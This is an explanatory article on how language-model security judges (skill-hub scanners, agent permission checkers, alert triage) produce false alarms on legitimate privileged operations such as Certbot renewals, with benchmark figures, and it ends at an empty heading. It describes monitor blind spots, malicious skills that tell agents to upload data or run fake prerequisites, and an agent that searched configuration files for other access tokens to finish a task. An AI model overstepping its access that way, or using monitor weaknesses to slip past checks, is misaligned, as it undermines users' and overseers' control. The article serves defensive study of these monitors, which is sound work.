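# False alarms by language-model security judges on legitimate privileged operations

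## What a language-model security judge is and how its errors are counted

A language-model security judge is a large language model used specifically to decide whether a piece of content or an action is a security threat. Software companies use such judges to vet add-ons for AI agents (language models that run commands and operate other software on someone's behalf), to approve or block what the agents do, and to sort the alerts that security tools raise. Depending on the job, the judge is also called a monitor, a permission checker or an LLM-based detector. It can err by letting an attack through or by flagging or blocking legitimate work, which is a false alarm. System administrators' work is prone to causing false alarms because much of it looks, command by command, like an intrusion.

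For example, an administrator might ask an agent to renew a web server's certificate with Certbot, a free program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and set up an encrypted connection. It expires, so someone has to replace it regularly. The agent opens the private key, the secret file that goes with the certificate, to check that the two match. It writes the new files under /etc/letsencrypt, a system directory. Then it restarts the web server as root, the administrator account on Linux, so that the server loads the new certificate.

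All of this is ordinary. According to the Certbot Project's *Certbot Documentation* (2026), most users need root or administrator access to run Certbot. The private key must stay secret, but the web server has to be able to read it. The manual also includes instructions for a scheduled job that runs as root twice a day, and for scripts that stop the web server before a renewal and restart it afterwards.

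A thief who has broken into the machine can use the same steps. With a copy of the private key, the thief can pose as the site. The thief can also add a file to a system directory that defines a new background service. Starting that service as root runs the thief's program, which then restarts after every reboot. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes both methods. Its *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) covers the search for key files, including those with the .pem extension that Certbot uses, and its *Create or Modify System Process* (2020) covers malicious service files. Both entries list the malware TeamPCP Cloud Stealer. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), the criminal group TeamPCP spent part of 2026 slipping credential stealers and backdoors into legitimate developer tools through updates that looked normal.

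A judge therefore can't tell the administrator's agent from the thief just by seeing it read the key, write to the system directory and restart a service as root. The judge also needs to know who asked for the work, where the key goes next and what the new file will run. Human defenders have the same trouble with intruders who use the tools already on a machine, a practice security agencies call "living off the land." *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes weaknesses in network defense that make such activity hard to distinguish from legitimate behavior.

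### Three places where judges work

A judge can review the certificate job before the agent is able to do it, as the agent acts, or after the work ends.

The earliest point at which a judge can be used is when an agent skill is vetted. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task, such as certificate renewal. People share skills on public hubs such as ClawHub, where automated detectors, many of them built on language models, read each skill before users install it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the material as the main instruction file, its metadata, and any bundled scripts and reference documents. At this stage there is no user, request or server, so the judge can only assess what the skill would do and whether that fits its author's stated purpose.

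The judge usually returns a list of findings, each with a severity, and often an overall verdict. On one ClawHub (2026) verdict page, for example, the model gpt-5-mini rated an installer for a security plugin "suspicious" with medium confidence, summarized its reasons, and gave guidance for anyone thinking of installing it. The hub acts on such output before the user does. When OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, introduced scanning through the malware service VirusTotal, it automatically approved benign skills, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

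A judge can next be used when the agent proposes a command. Coding agents used to ask a person for permission before doing anything consequential. Several products, including Claude Code in auto mode and OpenAI's Codex, now let a judge answer the permission prompt instead. Codex runs its agent inside a sandbox, a restricted area where ordinary commands need no approval, and a review begins when the agent asks to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a second agent that receives a compact transcript: the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results, and the exact action awaiting approval. In the certificate case, the reviewer would see the administrator's request and the command to restart the web server as root.

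The reviewer approves or denies each action and gives a reason. Software acts on that decision before any person does. An approved command runs at once. A denial goes back to the working agent with an instruction to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. After three denials in a row, Codex ends the turn. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks that retry too.

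The last point is triage, after the event. Large organizations run a security operations center (SOC), a team that reviews the alerts from their security tools. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates the tools that generate alerts from the later work of filtering, ranking and connecting them. The certificate renewal could easily trigger an alert. One of MITRE ATT&CK's detection ideas for stolen keys is to look for a script that opens a directory of private keys and then makes network connections. Certbot does that in a routine renewal, because it has to contact the authority that issues the certificate.

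A judge triaging alerts reads each alert and the related log entries, which may not mention the administrator's request. It may recommend dropping the alert, give it a priority, or write a summary for an analyst. Tier 1 analysts usually sort the alerts first, and Tier 2 analysts investigate the ones that Tier 1 escalates. A false alarm in triage takes up an analyst's time. In vetting, it loses a skill's author some users, and during a task, it forces the agent to retry or stops the job.

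### Sensitive, risky, unauthorized and malicious

A privileged operation is an action that needs elevated permission or touches a sensitive resource, such as using a credential, running as administrator, or changing a production system. Official lists of privileged functions closely match the certificate job. CSF Tools' *03.01.07*, which reproduces a US government security requirement, includes changes to system configuration and the management of cryptographic keys. NIST's *privileged user*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the person who performs such functions as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to do what ordinary users may not, so the use of privilege is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

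People often confuse four descriptions of privileged operations. One is "sensitive", which describes what an action touches. A private key is just as sensitive during a routine renewal as when someone steals it.

"Risky" describes how much damage an operation could do, regardless of intent. The Certbot Project warns that deleting a certificate without first removing the references to it can break a server, and an honest administrator can make this mistake. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates risk from the verdict. On a skill's page, one label gives the risk level, meaning how much power the skill has when used as intended, and another gives the recommended response. A skill that publishes content under the user's account can be rated medium risk and recommended for review without being malicious.

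Whether an action is unauthorized depends on its authorization scope, the set of actions and targets that the user or organization has permitted for the task. This cannot be determined from the command alone. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files. The agent proposes to delete some that belong to a colleague, and the permission checker approves. When the request includes a rule that only the user's own files may be deleted, the checker blocks the same command. Similarly, in the certificate job, permission to restart the shop's web server does not extend to the payroll server next to it.

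An agent can take an unauthorized action while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens to finish the job. The search was not malicious, but it was sensitive, risky and unauthorized.

"Malicious" describes intent. In their study of skill hubs, Yang and colleagues call a skill malicious if it is designed to compromise the user, whether or not its behavior can do damage. If they cannot determine the intent, they call the skill suspicious. A skill with a legitimate purpose but potentially harmful behavior is risky, and one with a legitimate purpose and no identified harm is benign. A malicious skill need not perform any privileged operation. Their example is a skill that summarizes a spreadsheet and, as a last step, tells the agent to upload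 it to an outside address for "validation".

The administrator's renewal is therefore sensitive and somewhat risky, but neither unauthorized nor malicious. A judge that treats sensitivity and risk as proof that an action is unauthorized or malicious will raise a false alarm on it. Designers of these systems know the difference, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that the Codex reviewer considers the user's intent and approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested.

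### The four outcomes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge examines 1,000 privileged operations, 10 of which are harmful. Each operation is either harmful or benign, and the judge either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge flags or blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 8 (caught) | 2 (missed) | 10 |
| Benign | 99 (false alarms) | 891 (correctly allowed) | 990 |
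| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow. They differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of benign operations that the judge flags | 99 / 990 = 10% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful operations that the judge allows | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| Recall | Share of harmful operations that the judge flags | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real | 8 / 107 = about 7.5% |

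Recall and the miss rate always add up to one. Readers often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, but those two need not add up to one. This judge flags 10% of benign operations, and about 92.5% of its alarms are false. A vendor could quote the first figure and an analyst the second, and both would be correct about the same product. Accuracy is less useful than any of these four measures, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right 990 times in 1,000, while this one is right 899 times.

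Names vary between fields. Anthropic writes of a false-negative rate where others write of a miss rate, and for permission checkers Yang and colleagues prefer "false-block rate" to "false-positive rate". Their formulas are the ones above in symbols. For each action i, let y be 1 if the action is out of scope and 0 if not, and let ŷ be 1 if the checker blocks it and 0 if not:

Miss rate = Σ yᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

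False-block rate = Σ (1 − yᵢ)ŷᵢ / Σ (1 − yᵢ)

The results of such formulas depend on how researchers treat a missing answer and whose judgment they measure. Yang and colleagues count a permission checker's failure to answer as a block, because the products treat it that way, so a missing answer on a benign action adds to the false-block rate. For alert triage, Ndichu and colleagues define a separate uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Their false-positive rate uses the analyst's label for each alert, so it measures the analyst's final judgment, not the tool's.

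The other, larger choice is how to define "harmful". The skill-hub study reserves the word "malicious" for bad intent and excludes risky and suspicious skills from its evaluation. The permission study labels an action by whether its targets lie inside the permitted set, regardless of intent. Suppose the certificate agent mistakenly tries to restart the payroll server and a judge blocks it. The block counts as a correct detection if the label is "unauthorized", but as a false alarm if the label is "malicious". Error rates from studies with different labels are therefore not directly comparable, even when the rates have the same name.

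The base rate is the share of examined operations that are truly harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The judge does not affect the base rate, but precision depends on both the base rate and the judge's error rates.

The judge's operator controls the threshold, the suspicion score above which the judge raises an alarm or blocks an operation. If the operator lowers it, the judge in the example might catch 9 of the 10 harmful operations and flag 198 benign ones, for a false-positive rate of 20%. With a higher threshold, it might catch 5 of the harmful operations and flag only 10 benign ones, about 1%. The underlying judge is the same in both cases, so a false-positive rate is of little use without the miss rate at the same threshold.

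A judge's threshold can be a numeric cutoff or an instruction in its prompt. AI-Infra-Guard, a skill detector from the Chinese company Tencent, starts each skill at a safety score of 100 and subtracts points for every finding, so lower scores mean less safe skills. It gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a cutoff for their study of skill hubs. They counted a score of 60 or less as a block, and one high-severity finding or two medium-severity findings are enough to bring a skill down to that level. If a judge answers only yes or no, the wording of its prompt sets the threshold, for instance through an instruction to block when in doubt.

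## Why judges mistake sensitive operations for malicious ones

ClawHub's detectors flag a large share of its skills. For their study of skill hubs, Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 ClawHub skills and gathered the audit reports of two detectors, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. SkillSpector reported at least one finding for 91.4% of the skills and advised against installing 45.8% of them. A finding rated high or critical appeared in 50.4% of SkillSpector's reports and 28.0% of AI-Infra-Guard's.

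SkillSpector's advice implies that nearly half of a public hub is malware, which is hard to believe. An earlier analysis of 98,380 public skills, which Yang and colleagues cite, confirmed only 157 malicious ones. An analysis on that scale will miss some attacks, but the true count would have to be nearly 300 times higher to match SkillSpector's advice. The crawl cannot show which warnings were wrong, because nobody has established what each of its skills does. To find that out, the researchers needed skills they already knew to be malicious or benign.

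### How often six detectors were wrong

Yang and colleagues ran six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Public hubs use four of them: SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard, Cisco's skill-scanner, and ClawHub's rule engine, which the researchers call ClawHub-Mod. The other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, are community tools that had done well in other benchmarks.

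ClawHub-Mod and skillscan-security use only fixed rules. SkillSpector and skill-scanner can run on rules alone or add a language model. AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter always use a model. Skill-vetter is itself an agent skill that guides a coding agent through a review. The researchers tested each detector that used a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

Five of the datasets are synthetic, with attacks built by the datasets' creators. The other two contain skills from public registries, and Yang and colleagues checked their labels by hand. One of these, MalWild, labeled 157 skills as malicious. The researchers agreed about 95 of them, judged 34 to be benign, and left out the remaining 28, which were either risky or of unclear intent.

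The table gives the share of benign skills that each detector blocked, with its recall in parentheses.

| Detector | Rules only | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| skill-vetter | – | 6.3% (93.0%) | 7.1% (92.4%) | 30.8% (94.6%) |
| SkillSpector | 17.3% (52.0%) | 7.0% (68.7%) | 10.3% (85.8%) | 22.2% (94.2%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 13.6% (87.5%) | 7.3% (79.8%) | 8.5% (86.1%) |
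| skill-scanner | 12.0% (36.1%) | 17.8% (95.1%) | 17.6% (94.1%) | 16.6% (88.1%) |
| skillscan-security | 50.4% (85.1%) | – | – | – |
| ClawHub-Mod | 0.0% (7.4%) | – | – | – |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the highest F1 of any combination, a score based on precision and recall. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of benign ones, but none of the hubs in the study runs it. Among the detectors that hubs run, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 scored highest, and it blocked 17.8% of benign skills.

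False alarms also occur without language models. Skillscan-security, which doesn't use one, blocked half of the benign skills. ClawHub-Mod blocked no benign skills, partly because the researchers counted only its "malicious" verdict as a block, not its milder "suspicious" one. It also let through more than nine in ten malicious skills.

The detectors do worse on benign skills that look dangerous than these averages suggest. The 34 benign skills in MalWild are a good test because they had entered that dataset as malware. The published recall and F1 scores imply that skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 blocked 8 of the 34 (a 24% false-positive rate) and that skill-scanner with the same model blocked 14 (41%). A larger benchmark, *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), found a similar weakness. On skills from held-out sources, one detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but flagged 62.4% of the benign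 ones.

### What set off the false alarms

The 16 test runs blocked benign skills 1,445 times. For each block, Yang and colleagues checked up to three of the detector's findings against the skill and assigned each one a cause, which gave 2,790 findings in total. The shares below are of findings, not skills, because the same skill can be blocked by several detectors under several models. The last column excludes the runs that used only rules.

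| Cause | Findings | Share of all | Share in runs with a language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access to credentials or local state | 1,016 | 36% | 32% |
| Exploitable-code pattern | 522 | 19% | 19% |
| Mismatch between declared scope and behavior | 345 | 12% | 16% |
| Instruction-like text | 284 | 10% | 9% |
| Installer or remote code | 261 | 9% | 9% |
| Limited analyzability | 175 | 6% | 8% |
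| Harmful content, dependencies, hidden text | 187 | 7% | 7% |

The shares in the two columns are close, so the causes are not limited to pattern matching. The two columns are not fully independent, though, because SkillSpector and skill-scanner still apply their rules when they use a model.

In most of these findings, the judge infers what a skill's author wants from what the skill touches. But nearly all skills touch something sensitive. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched 64,324 ClawHub skills for text that suggested any of twelve privileged capabilities, such as reading credentials or running shell commands, and found at least one in 85% of the skills. More than half showed signs of shell commands, and more than half showed signs of network access. Their search patterns are crude and unvalidated, but even a rough count shows that these signs are too common to pick out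 the few malicious skills.

Undeclared network access is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the skillscan-security rule that detects it flagged 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. A match multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 1.6.

Adding up many weak signs of malice does not prevent false alarms, because some legitimate skills contain nearly all of those signs. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that uses rules and statistics, with no language model, to rate each skill's suspicious content from 0 to 100. The researchers ran it on the main instruction files of 138,133 public skills, and only 1.75% reached the alarm threshold of 25. When they read the top-scoring skills by hand, most were legitimate security tools, including antivirus scanners and skills for penetration testing (authorized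 attacks that look for weaknesses). Such tools need the commands, network connections and credential paths that attackers use. The researchers did not scan the scripts that come with the skills, where malicious code usually sits, so their result is weak evidence of how common malicious skills are.

ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* found much the same with eight scanners, all with their language models turned off. It took the five skills that each scanner ranked as most severe and had AI agents review the 40 results. The agents found no malicious skills. In 31 cases the scanner had correctly matched a pattern that served a legitimate purpose, and in 9 it was simply wrong. Several of the top-ranked skills were malware detectors whose own rules describe the attacks they look for. The evidence is weaker than a human review would be, but it agrees with what Chen and colleagues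 saw.

### A key sent back to its issuer

Credentials and local state were the largest cause of false alarms. Yang and colleagues attribute 47% of the findings in this group to normal use of a service, such as logging in. Another 39% involved local files, as when a skill reads its own configuration. The remaining 14% came from placeholders, descriptions and stray keywords.

Their example of the first problem is ClawCall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user. The instructions in ClawHub's *ClawCall* describe what happens when, for example, a user asks an agent to confirm a doctor's appointment. The agent sends the phone number and a short briefing to ClawCall's server, which places the call and returns an API key that identifies the user's account. The agent saves the key, either in a secure store or in a file in the user's configuration directory. Every few seconds, it checks with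 the server whether the call has ended, sending the key each time to identify whose call it is.

One of the detectors blocked the skill for sending the key. Like a credential thief, ClawCall reads a secret from the user's machine and sends it to an outside server. But that server issued the key and already has it, so sending it back discloses nothing.

Some detection rules do not take into account who receives a credential. The documentation for an early version of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* lists a rule that flags credentials sent over the network and rates every match as critical. The rule's description does not distinguish between sending a key to the service that issued it and sending it to an unknown party.

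A judge can get this case right from the skill's text alone, which shows that the same server issues and receives the key. ClawHub's scan of Jindal's *ClawCall*, the hub listing for the skill, correctly rated the skill benign with high confidence because the declared network access and the instructions matched the stated purpose and the skill asked for no unrelated credentials. The scan also fairly noted that keeping the key in a plain file is a privacy concern and that the service records calls, but neither point required blocking the skill.

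The error is common enough that some skill authors now expect it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for research agents, reports that its own security scans produced at least one critical finding for 11 of its skills, and that 8 of those 11 name a variable that looks like a credential. The library's guide to the results calls this a systematic false positive, because the skill reads its own key and calls its own service. The maintainers have an interest in clearing their own work, but Yang and colleagues independently found the same pattern.

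### An installer that the judge cannot read

Installers are harder to judge. The *Installation* page for SDKMAN!, a widely used tool for managing software development kits, gives a one-line setup command. The command uses the program curl to download a script from the project's site and passes it straight to a shell, which runs it with the user's permissions. Nobody reads the script before it runs, and the site could serve a different one later.

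SkillSpector flagged a skill that contained this command because someone could compromise the download source, which is true of any software that people download. According to Yang and colleagues, about a third of the findings on installers came from rules that match commands like this one, and most of the rest came from detectors reasoning about what might go wrong. In both cases, the detector found a way the skill could cause harm and treated it as a sign that the author intends harm.

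Judges have some reason to suspect installers. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms, and 86.3% of them used a fake prerequisite. One posed as a helper for Google Workspace, and its "Prerequisites" section instructed the agent to download and run a supposedly required program called openclaw-agent. A judge that ignored installers would miss the most common attack in that collection.

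Unlike the phone-call skill, the SDKMAN command does not contain the information needed to clear it. That means knowing whether the site belongs to the real project, whether the skill needs that software, and what the script does. Yang and colleagues had turned off web access and code execution for skill-vetter, so it could not have fetched the script even if its instructions had said to. The model may have learned about a well-known project like SDKMAN from its training data, but an equally legitimate installer from a small project lacks that advantage.

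Several detectors treated missing information as a reason to block a skill, when they could reasonably have reported an inconclusive result. Yang and colleagues call this cause of false alarms limited analyzability. Skill-scanner assigns high severity to skills it could not fully inspect, and one high-severity finding is enough to block a skill. Skill-vetter raised security concerns when a skill's code was missing or inaccessible. A skill can therefore fail review without containing anything suspicious.

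### Code, scope and instructions

The findings on exploitable code concern operations such as database queries, network requests and shell commands, which are dangerous if an attacker controls their inputs. In 54% of the findings, the inputs came only from the user, local files or the skill itself. In another 45%, the detector had misclassified the text, for instance by treating an example in the documentation as code that would run. Skillscan-security flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as dynamic code execution. Only 1% of the findings involved input that an attacker could control, and even those were vulnerabilities caused by a mistake of the skill's author, not attacks.

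Comparing a skill's declared scope with its behavior takes purpose into account, but 39% of the findings in this group were still wrong or poorly supported. Another 43% identified a real mismatch, such as an exaggerated description or permissions broader than the skill needed, and in the remaining 18% the skill had left out a formal list of permissions. SkillSpector, which makes this comparison in a separate call to the language model, produced 231 of the group's 345 findings. In one of the wrong or poorly supported findings, skill-scanner reported that a skill used the Bash shell without declaring it, although the skill had declared Bash for running Python. The rule recognized only the bare tool name, so the author's narrower, more careful declaration caused the alarm.

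Detectors also flag legitimate skills because they contain instruction-like text. Prompt injection is an attack that hides commands in text an agent reads, so detectors search for commands, but a skill consists largely of commands to an agent. In one skill, the line "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" moves a multistep job to its next stage, but a detector flagged it as an attempt to get around the user's approval. Of the findings in this group, 45% concerned instructions that served the task, 40% came from keywords such as "system" or "policy" used in unrelated senses, and 15% identified a possible weakness, such as a skill following comments written by outsiders.

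Tools built for other purposes can fail almost completely on skills. Guo and colleagues tested software supply-chain scanners and prompt-injection defenses on them, and the worst of the more sensitive tools flagged 3,979 of 4,000 benign skills.

### How a detector combines its findings

A legitimate skill can be blocked even when the language model understands it correctly. Skill-scanner merges the findings from its rules and its model, and keeps the higher severity when both report the same problem. The model can add a finding or make one more severe, but it cannot remove one that a rule has raised. If a rule flags an ordinary login, the skill stays blocked even when the model finds no problem.

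Adding a model to skill-scanner can therefore only increase its false alarms. With rules alone, it blocked 71 of the 591 benign skills, or 12.0%. With a model, it blocked between 98 and 105. Each of those totals includes the original 71, so the model could not have prevented about 70% of the false alarms. This also explains why skill-scanner's false-positive rate varied little between models.

Cisco's *FAQ* for skill-scanner describes an optional second pass in which a language model reviews all findings and filters out likely false positives. Yang and colleagues do not list this pass among their test settings, so the rates of 16.6% to 17.8% are for the scanner without it.

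SkillSpector already does something similar. After its rules and its model produce findings, a second model pass checks each finding against the file and keeps only those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. The false-positive rate was 17.3% with rules alone. It fell to 7.0% with Qwen3.6 and 10.3% with DeepSeek-V4, but rose to 22.2% with GPT-5.4, which added more false findings than the review removed. The review also sometimes discards real attacks.

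The surviving findings then go into a score. In the early version that NVIDIA documents, a high-severity finding adds 25 points and a critical one adds 50. Executable scripts multiply the total by 1.3, and the advice becomes "do not install" at 51. A skill that installs a tool with a command like SDKMAN's and also reads an access token scores 50 if both findings survive the review, at 25 points each, and the advice is caution. If its author adds a helper script, the score rises to 65 and the advice changes to "do not install", although the script itself may be harmless. The score measures how many sensitive things a skill does, and a useful skill for a system administrator will do quite a few.

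### The same instructions with another model

The choice of model changed skill-vetter's false-positive rate more than any other detector's. Given the same instructions and skills, it blocked 6.3% of benign skills with Qwen3.6, 7.1% with DeepSeek-V4 and 30.8% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 caught 16 more malicious skills than Qwen3.6 but blocked 145 more benign ones. It also used nearly twice as many tokens per skill, so the extra false alarms did not come from less processing.

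In AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 blocked 8.5% of benign skills and Qwen3.6 blocked 13.6%, so GPT-5.4 is not simply the strictest of the three models. False alarms seem to depend on how a model interprets a particular set of instructions. Skill-vetter's instructions list warning signs, such as credential access, and leave the agent to judge whether a skill's permissions fit its purpose. One model may treat the warning signs as reasons to reject a skill, while another treats them as things to look into. This is a guess, but it fits the drop in false alarms with all three models when the researchers added guidance on telling benign behavior from attacks.

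A published false-positive rate applies only to the detector and model that were tested together. A hub that replaced the model behind its detector could get five times as many false alarms with the same instructions, and skill authors would see only that their skills were suddenly being flagged as dangerous.

Individual verdicts can change between runs even when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based detector three times with Qwen3.6. On the MalWild skills, skill-vetter's verdict changed between runs for 33.3% of the skills, and AI-Infra-Guard's changed for 64.3%. Changes were much rarer on most of the synthetic datasets. Overall scores usually stayed about the same because new errors replaced those that disappeared, but the instability still matters to a skill's author, who may see it pass one day and fail the next.

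### Whether a warning about risk is useful anyway

A defender of these detectors could argue that many of the "false alarms" are correct warnings about risk, which the researchers wrongly counted as mistaken accusations of malice. A user may want to know that a skill runs a remote script or keeps a key in a plaintext file, even if its author is honest.

Some security scanners label suspicious behavior separately from malicious behavior. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* reserves "malicious" for behavior with high-confidence proof and uses "suspicious" for behavior that could be malicious or benign depending on context the scanner does not have. Among 61,990 skills that Xiong and Zhang examined, ClawHub's language-model scanner had labeled 22,862 suspicious and only one malicious.

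The defense is partly right, but Yang and colleagues' breakdown suggests that it applies to a minority of the findings. By their description, roughly 200 of the 2,790 findings (7%) identified a real problem: a skill that did not match its declared scope, an input that an attacker could control, or an opening for outside text to steer the agent. If every finding about installers, missing permission lists and uninspected files also counts as a fair warning, the share rises to about a quarter. The rest mostly concerned ordinary logins, local file handling, harmless code and misread text, and warnings about those don't help users judge risk either.

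Xiong and Zhang tested the broader standard directly. Two annotators with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, whether or not it was malicious. Access to something sensitive was not enough on its own. The annotators had also flagged 67% of the skills that the language-model scanner flagged. The scanner caught 61% of the skills the annotators flagged, and it flagged about 19% of the rest.

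Those rates imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool deserved review, so a flag raised the chance that a skill deserved review from 39% to 67%. That helps a person decide which skills to look at first, but it is a poor basis for telling a user not to install something, since a third of the flags were unjustified even by this generous standard. The pool was also small and unusual, containing only the 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an older archive, so the rates for the whole hub may be different.

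Scanners also disagree more than we would expect if they all measured the same kind of risk. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. The scanners may be checking for different risks, which would explain some of the disagreement, but a user who sees a single "suspicious" label can't tell which risk it refers to.

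Holzbauer and colleagues also rechecked skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based analyzer had flagged, by giving a language model parts of the GitHub project that each skill came from. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This is strong evidence that context removes many alarms, but the figure probably underestimates the real danger. The model saw only up to 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's README, plus up to 100 lines from each of at most three other files. A careful attacker can also put a malicious skill in a respectable-looking project. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects benign, but that sample is too small to rule out that one project in ten is malicious.

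Yang and colleagues' study cannot settle how useful risk warnings are, because they removed the skills needed to answer that question. They excluded every skill they had classed as risky or suspicious, because the detectors do not clearly separate these groups from malicious skills. Their numbers for the two registry datasets imply that they dropped 54 such skills, slightly more than the 53 benign skills they kept from those datasets. They also did not count milder warnings, so a benign skill that SkillSpector marked "caution" was recorded as correctly allowed.

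Many skills for administrators would fall into the excluded group. For example, a skill that renews certificates with Certbot has an honest purpose, but a mistake could take the site down. If Yang and colleagues had found it in one of the registry datasets, they would probably have classed it as risky and left it out. They checked only those two datasets for potential harm. The other 538 of the 591 benign skills came from synthetic datasets and kept their original labels. Some of those may be risky too, but skill-vetter's false-positive rates of 6.3% to 30.8% are not broken down by risk. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often skill-vetter would block the certificate skill, or how often a warning about it would help the person installing it.

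## Why a judge often cannot tell whether an action was authorized

Unlike a skill detector, a permission checker can read the user's request, but requests often leave out information it needs to determine whether an action was authorized. When a request includes that information, the checker should be able to let the certificate renewal through and stop a restart of the payroll server.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the old jobs on a shared computing cluster for a range of support tickets. The agent lists the jobs and proposes to cancel job-dev-4819-x. Whether the cancellation is legitimate depends on who owns the job and on whether the user meant only their own jobs or everyone's. The job listing may show the owner, but some judges never read the results of earlier commands. The user may also not have said whose jobs they meant.

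Without those two facts, the checker receives the same text whether or not the cancellation is authorized, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. This causes both false blocks and misses. If the checker blocks a share p of such commands, it blocks a share p of the authorized ones and misses a share 1 − p of the unauthorized ones. The two error rates add up to 100% for any p, so a stricter checker reduces misses only by increasing false blocks.

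*Same Action, Different Justification* compares pairs of runs that end in an identical action, authorized in one run and unauthorized in the other. Three judges, shown only the tool's name, target and parameters, got almost none of the pairs right when the runs differed in what someone had delegated to the agent.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tests judges on a violation that is visible only when two runs are compared. When reviewing one action at a time, eight of nine judges never blocked it in 30 attempts. When the same nine models saw both runs, eight caught it all 30 times and the ninth caught it 17 times. The models were able to recognize the violation, but a single action did not give them enough information to do so.

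When the checker has the request, its wording matters a great deal. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of agent defenses, used the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, to make Claude Code's agent propose particular actions. Auto mode denied some of them, but it allowed every one when the same instruction was in the user's message.

### A benchmark of ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests that leave the scope unclear. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine operations work, which consists of deleting old code branches, canceling jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. Some requests name a target outright, such as "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a". Others are less explicit, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer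 key lists the targets the agent may change and similar ones it must leave alone.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labeled each one safe or unsafe by comparing it with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Auto mode approved 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 19.8%.

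These figures describe the whole product, including actions that its judge never reviewed. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the judge, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. In the test environments, an agent that couldn't find the usual command could often get the same effect by editing the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Of the 160 actions that reached the judge, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). It therefore blocked unsafe actions (30%) about as often as safe ones, as a judge choosing at random would.

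The judge was stricter when the stakes were higher, but no more accurate. Half of the requests concerned a high-impact environment, such as a production queue. The product's false-positive rate rose from 9.2% on low-impact requests to 34.8% on high-impact ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. In the restart tasks, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 authorized actions, often restarts of production services that the user was entitled to request. The agent retried some blocked commands one at a time, which inflates that count.

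Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% on production traffic and a miss rate of 17% on real cases in which an agent overstepped. Ji and colleagues got much worse results, but they do not think these contradict Anthropic's. Their benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while most of an ordinary developer's commands are nowhere near the boundary between the two.

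The answer key also contains rules that the requests do not. In the job tasks, the broadest requests omit the word "my" and ask the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, but the key still permits action only on the user's own jobs. A human assistant could easily take such a request to include other people's jobs, so some of the judge's "misses" are reasonable readings of what the user wrote.

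### Three permission checkers on the same tasks

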